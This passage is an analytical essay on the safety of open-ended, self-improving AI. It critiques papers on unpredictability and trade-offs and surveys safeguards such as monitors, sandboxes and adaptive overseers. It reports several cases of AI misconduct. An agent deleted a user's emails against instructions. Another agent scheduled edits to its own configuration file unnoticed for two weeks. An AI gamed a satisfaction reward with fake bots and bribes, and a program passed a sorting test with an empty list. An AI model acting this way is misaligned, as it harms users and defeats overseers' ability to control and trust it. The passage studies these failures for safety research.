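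The mathematics also has a smaller gap. Sheth and colleagues assume that a higher loss means a lower predicted probability. This is true for a single artifact under common measures of loss, but they apply it to averages, where it can fail. Suppose that one artifact is equally likely to be either of two designs. An observer who knows this gives the actual design a probability of 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit. A later artifact has an 80% chance of being one familiar design and a 20% chance of being one of 100 equally likely strange ones. Its average loss is higher, at about 2.05 bits, but the average probability of the actual design is also higher, at 64%. Artifacts can therefore become harder to predict in the formal sense even though most of them are familiar. The system could still be unsafe if the strange ones are dangerous.

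Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what an agent will do. The difference is one of degree, since GenProg had a fixed score and its programmers still did not foresee that it would "sort" a list by returning an empty one.

They also describe other risks:

- **Control.** A search without a fixed goal is hard to steer, and guidance may go out of date as the system and its surroundings change.
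- **Alignment.** Designers' values enter through the design of the whole process instead of a stated objective. Components that are harmless separately may do harm together.
- **Traceability.** Small early differences can have large later effects, which makes results hard to reproduce or explain.
- **Cost.** A long search may use a great deal of computation and find nothing useful.
- **Society.** Artifacts may appear faster than people can understand or regulate them, and may gradually change what people value. It may also be unclear who is responsible for harm.

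Some of these depend more on engineering than on open-endedness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, recorded every agent's ancestry. A developer who saves the random numbers and all outside inputs can in principle replay a simulated run exactly, but not months of contact with the real world.

One of the paper's main examples is an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails. The user had told it to ask for confirmation first, but the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its working memory. The user could not stop it remotely. The failure was unexpected, but deleting emails is not a novel behaviour. A confirmation step enforced by software outside the agent would probably have prevented it.

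### Unpredictable artifacts, predictable harm

The random walk used in this reference to test the 2024 definition also shows why unpredictability and danger are different things. A marker starts at 0 and moves 1 to the left or right on each coin toss, and its position becomes harder and harder to forecast. Suppose that some feature of that position causes harm. The table shows what an observer can calculate before the first toss.

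| | Step 100 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error in forecasting the position | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the marker is on an odd number | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that it is exactly at 0 | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Chance that it is at 10 or above | 18% | 46% |
| Chance that it has reached 10 at least once | 32% | 92% |

How predictable a system is doesn't determine how safe it is. After an even number of steps, the marker is always on an even number. If harm requires an odd number at an even step, a single safety certificate holds forever, however unpredictable the position becomes. If harm requires the marker to be exactly at 0, the risk is lower at each later even step, even though the position is harder to predict. But if reaching 10 does harm, the marker will eventually get there with probability 1, as it will to any fixed line, so an observer can be sure of the harm and uncertain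 only about its timing.

The last two rows also show a weakness in the risk measure, which considers one artifact at a time. The marker is certain to reach 10 eventually, but the chance that it is at 10 or above at any particular step never exceeds 50%. The measure also misses how small risks add up. If each artifact independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, each one falls below a 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63% after 1,000 artifacts and over 99% after 5,000.

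This is a stronger argument against permanent certification than the argument from novelty, and it applies to any process that runs long enough, even one that makes the same product every day. To keep the total risk below 1% forever, the acceptable risk per artifact would have to keep shrinking, for example from 0.5% to 0.25% to 0.125%. An open-ended system is meant to run indefinitely, so its developers face this problem even if its artifacts never become more dangerous.

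### Watching the system as it runs

The certification argument is based on novelty and leaves out learnability. Learnability makes later artifacts easier to forecast for an observer who keeps watching the system, so a reviewer who follows it over time may have a much easier task than someone who certifies it once.

However, the two conditions do not determine whether the reviewer's task gets easier or harder over time. Suppose the size of the marker's steps can change during the walk. All three versions below satisfy both novelty and learnability.

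| Size of step number $k$ | Expected squared error for the next position, after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{k}$ | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $k$ | 121 | about 1 million |

A reviewer who keeps watching can forecast the next position more and more accurately in the first version, while in the last version each new position is more surprising than the one before. Someone would have to measure how well reviewers predict a real system's next artifact as it runs to know which version it resembles.

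Safety may not require prediction if people can react quickly enough. If the marker again moves in steps of size 1 and a reviewer sees each position three steps late, the marker can be at most three places beyond where the reviewer sees it. If reaching 10 does harm, the reviewer can prevent it by stopping the marker on seeing it at 6, when it can be no further than 9. With a delay of nine steps, the reviewer would have to stop the marker on seeing it at the start.

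Reviewers of real agents can be much slower. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later, when the job could have run about 14 times. Their task is also harder. In the random walk, reviewers know where the dangerous line is and that the marker cannot jump over it, but with a new kind of artifact they may know neither.

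### What the undecidability results cover

"Unpredictable" has a stricter meaning in the theory of computation. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, linked undecidability to open-ended evolution. A journal version followed in 2018. They make these assumptions:

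- The system is deterministic, and a program can compute each of its states. It has infinitely many possible states and never repeats one.
- The system is adapted at a given time if a program of at most $\epsilon$ bits can turn its state into a description of its environment. For example, an organism is adapted if a short set of rules leads from its genes to the location of food.
- The system is adapted at infinitely many times.
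- The complexity of the adapted states keeps growing without large drops. The authors call this strong open-ended evolution.

The last assumption rules out trivial cases, such as a program that prints every possible string in order. It also requires a measure of complexity that gives low scores to random strings as well as repetitive ones. One such measure, sophistication, divides an object's description into a program that captures its structure and a remainder that records only random detail, and counts only the program's length.

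The theorem states that no program can list the times at which such a system is adapted. A corollary is that any program can identify only a limited number of them. The proof is by contradiction. If a program could list the times, that program plus a number giving a state's position in the list would be enough to describe any adapted state. The program's length is fixed, and a random number adds almost no structure. Infinitely many adapted states would therefore have low sophistication, which contradicts the assumption that complexity never drops much.

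This result does not make open-ended systems entirely unpredictable. Anyone can still compute the state at step 1,000 by running the system for 1,000 steps. The theorem also concerns adaptation, not harm. Other properties of the same system may be easy to prove, such as the fact that the marker in the random walk is never on an odd number at an even step.

The paper does not discuss a further difficulty. Someone could run the system and, in parallel, try every program of at most $\epsilon$ bits on every state, counting a state as adapted whenever one of these programs produced the environment. This procedure would eventually find every adapted state, although not in order. The corollary rules out such a procedure. If the corollary is correct, it seems to follow that no computable system in a computable environment can meet all the assumptions. The only example of strong open-ended evolution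 that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give is consistent with this, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

Real computers also have a finite number of states. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* that a finite, deterministic system with no outside influence must eventually repeat itself. A row of $w$ on-off cells does so within $2^w$ steps. Their definition of unbounded evolution therefore applies only to part of a larger system, when its surroundings let that part run longer without repeating than it could alone.

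Every question about the future of a closed system of this kind is decidable, because one can run the system until it repeats. That takes at most about a million steps for 20 cells, but it could take $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps for 300 cells, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The obstacle for real computers is therefore time, not undecidability. An agent connected to the internet is also unpredictable because its future depends on what other people and programs send it.

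López-Díaz and colleagues cite the 2018 theorem as a reason to study mechanisms related to undecidability, such as random switching between sets of rules. They simulated 1,000 networks of 100 on-off switches at each level of connectivity, for a million steps each. Randomly switching the rules raised their measure of novelty in sparsely connected networks with uniform wiring, but the measure fell almost to zero when the wiring was uneven and the timing of updates was random. These results compare ways of sustaining novelty but don't show that any question about the networks is undecidable. The ordinary deterministic version has at most $2^{100}$ states, so it must eventually repeat.

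Undecidability does not prevent developers from refusing to run any program that lacks a proof of safety. Some safe programs will then never run because nobody finds a proof, which means lost opportunities rather than danger.

### Replies from the builders

Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They group the dangers by how knowledge passes between people and AI. An AI may create something dangerous or pursue the wrong goal. People may be unable to guide it or understand what it creates, and society may not adapt in time. Systems that are safe separately may also interact badly. They regard solving these problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

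Part of their answer follows from their definition, under which a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it. This gives developers a good design goal, but it does not protect anyone from a system that misses the goal, because that system can keep running after it no longer counts as open-ended.

People can also learn from a system without being able to oversee it. Learnability requires only that their forecasts improve on average. A reviewer who has read hundreds of programs might predict the style of the next one well and still miss a single dangerous line. People may also understand an artifact only after it has done harm.

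Hughes and colleagues also suggest that some safety problems may be impossible to foresee but solvable once they appear. They want safety to be anti-fragile, a term Nassim Taleb uses for things that gain strength from shocks. People would monitor the system, respond quickly to each failure and end up better protected. Aviation has become safer partly because investigators learned from crashes.

This works only if the first failure of each kind is small enough to survive. Fixing one kind of failure does not prevent the next, and a system that keeps producing novel artifacts may keep producing novel failures. In *Rainbow Teaming*, for example, retraining stopped almost all the known attacks, but a new search still found others that worked. Those failures did little harm because they happened in a laboratory. Developers could use the same approach for dangers they can reproduce safely, but not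 for a disaster that happens only once.

Richard Socher of Recursive replied more confidently on December 7, 2026. Lichtenberg reports in Fortune that Socher said "we define the rewards, we define the environments" about the company's self-improvement environments, and that he said this gives Recursive enough control. Socher also argued that self-improvement is gradual and needs computing power, which people have to supply.

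Socher's own example counts against relying on rewards. He described a company that tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score. The quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. When the company insists on real customers, the AI offers them a $1,000 gift certificate for each top rating. The company defined the reward both times, and its correction led to a new way of gaming the reward.

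Controlling the environment is a better safeguard, because an AI inside a well-built sandbox can bribe only simulated customers. But this protects people only while the AI stays inside the sandbox. Socher also describes the AI as evolving together with its environments, so the environments may later differ from what the developers originally defined.

Socher expects the market to correct what remains, because a company that has spent billions on a misaligned AI will turn it off. Lichtenberg remarks that this assumes someone can turn it off. It also assumes that the company notices the problem and is harmed by it. A company would soon notice gift certificates in its accounts, but it has less reason to act quickly on harm to outsiders. Socher himself called AI that gets better and better at hacking "a major issue".

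Recursive has released Flint, a 40-billion-parameter coding model that people can run on their own laptops, partly to reduce fears. Outsiders can test Flint, but testing a finished model does not show how the system that produces new models will behave.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Sheth and colleagues propose many safeguards as directions for research but test none of them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, survey methods that others have built for self-modifying systems. They point out that developers must control which changes persist, because later versions inherit every change the system accepts. They explain how each method works but give no figures for how well it works, so the best measurements come mostly from simpler systems.

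**Human selection.** People can choose which artifacts the system builds on, as Picbreeder's users did. But they can't judge a program at a glance, as they can a picture. Spending one minute on each of the million or so programs behind FunSearch's results would take a reviewer about eight years of full-time work. If the programs run in a secure sandbox, though, reviewers can concentrate on the few that leave it. This is harder with agents that learn in the real world, where even the first trial may do harm.

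Sheth and colleagues suggest using automatic monitors that need little compute to check every artifact and pass suspicious ones to better monitors or to people. That would save a great deal of time, but the first monitors may not flag a new kind of danger, and then the artifact would not be checked again.

**Bounded exploration.** A system can also avoid trying anything it predicts will be unsafe. Paolo and colleagues' test with a simulated arm is evidence that this can work, but only where people can define the unsafe zone in advance.

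Other methods restrict what the system may build. MermaidFlow, described in the survey by Dong and colleagues, allows only changes that leave an agent's workflow well formed and able to run. SEVerA goes further and accepts a program only after a formal proof that it has specified properties. Such a proof is the strongest answer to unpredictability because it covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried. But it covers only the properties people thought to specify, so a program proven never to delete files might still send them to a stranger.

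**Limits on novelty per step.** Developers could limit how much each artifact differs from the last, which would give reviewers time to keep up. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes an agent system with similar limits. The system caps the gain in its reward signal at 0.15 per round and stops for human review after five rounds or when it has spent three times its budget. Its security checks run outside the self-improvement loop, so the loop cannot change them.

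Capping how much a system's quality can improve does not limit how much its behaviour changes. In Tierra, flipping one bit was enough to turn a self-sufficient program into a parasite. Small changes can also add up. If reviewers compare each version only with the previous one and tolerate a 10% rise in risk each time, the risk can grow almost tenfold in 24 steps. Charles Ofria solved a similar problem in Avida by comparing each organism with its ancestors, not just its parent. Reviewers could likewise compare every version with a fixed standard.

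**Overseers that adapt.** A fixed overseer may fail to recognise new dangers, so Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. Several projects surveyed by Dong and colleagues apply this idea to attacks and defences. DARWIN keeps a collection of attacks that still work and uses new attacks to train the next version of its filter. EvoSafety stores verified defences in an external memory, so it does not have to keep modifying the model it protects. *Rainbow Teaming* gives the clearest figures for this general approach, but it tested only one round of retraining.

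An overseer that changes can itself get worse, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. To avoid this, *Qualixar OS* freezes the criteria of its automated judges until a person approves a change. This prevents drift, but the judges recognise new dangers no better than the last person who updated them could. Another way to reduce drift is to test for opposite errors. Membrane, for example, revises its safety memory both when an attack succeeds and when it refuses a harmless request. An overseer tested only on attacks could appear to improve simply by refusing more.

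**Continuous evaluation.** Developers can repeat safety tests as the system changes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) calls it an open question whether anyone can prove that a physical robot's self-improvement will never make it worse. Where no proof exists, it recommends checking repeatedly, throughout the robot's life, whether it has become worse. Repeated testing matters because the agents in experiments by Shao and colleagues became less safe while practising ordinary programming.

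Evaluation can also forecast how a model will behave in use. According to AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026), OpenAI introduced a method called Deployment Simulation in June 2026. It gives a new model the beginnings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and counts how often the model behaves badly. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of about 1.5, so if the method forecast 10 cases per million conversations, the true figure had about an even chance of being between 7 and 15. OpenAI also used the method to find a type of misbehaviour it had not seen before.

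This is direct evidence that people can sometimes forecast the rate of harm without being able to forecast each answer. But it comes from new versions of a chatbot whose users ask much the same kinds of question as before. A system that invents its own tasks may soon do things very different from those conversations, and there would then be little relevant data on which to base a forecast.

### Must speed, novelty and safety compete?

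Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces a three-way trade-off between speed (how fast the system produces artifacts), novelty (how original they are) and safety (how well the system avoids harm). They argue that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They conclude that the right balance depends on the use, with more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

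That advice is sensible, but they assert the trade-off instead of deriving it. They give no scale for any of the three quantities, and their evidence is the growth of OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had over 300,000 users and more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry that distributes the skills. These figures are consistent with OpenClaw growing faster than its security improved, but they don't show that growth and security must conflict. There is no comparison with a slower or less inventive project, and ordinary software that grows quickly also has vulnerabilities.

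The word "necessarily" is also too strong. Fixing a bug that both crashes a system and leaks private data makes the system faster and safer without making it less inventive. A trade-off could hold only for systems that are already as well designed as possible, and even then it would depend on which outcomes are harmful. If the harmful outcome were the marker landing on an odd number at an even step, tossing the coin twice as often would never cause it.

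Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, try to prove a different three-way conflict. They claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain isolated from people and stay as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time. In their model, the agents repeatedly train on their own text with no outside input, so their information about human safety standards can never increase.

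But the inequality behind this step also allows the information to stay the same, so Wang and colleagues have to add assumptions to show a decline. If a kind of safe behaviour makes up one in 1,000 of the agents' outputs, a training set of 1,000 outputs will contain no example of it 37% of the time. They assume that the behaviour then becomes rarer, which is plausible. But a developer could prevent this by keeping a fixed set of safety examples in every round of training, without any new information from people.

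Their observations come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one thread about destroying civilisation, agents added details instead of objecting. In another, they developed a mock religion called Crustafarianism. Wang and colleagues selected these cases, so the cases do not show how common such behaviour is. Some of it may be role play. It is also unclear whether Moltbook is isolated, since people run the agents and can influence what they post. Even if the theorem holds, it does not apply to a system that people continue to correct.

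A real trade-off does appear when safety depends on people reacting in time, and the random walk shows its form. Suppose that a system makes $r$ changes a day, that no change moves it further than a distance $c$, and that people take $d$ days to review a change and respond. The system can then move at most $r \times c \times d$ before they react. If the nearest danger is at a distance $m$ from the last state they reviewed, they can always stop the system in time provided that

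$$r \times c \times d < m$$

With ten changes a day, each of at most one unit, and a two-day review, the danger has to be more than 20 units away. If the system doubles its speed, the developers must halve the size of each change or review twice as fast to keep the same margin. They therefore have to trade speed against novelty only while the review time stays fixed, and better review tools would allow more of both. The calculation also requires knowing roughly where the danger is, which people are least likely to know when a system produces a new kind of artifact.
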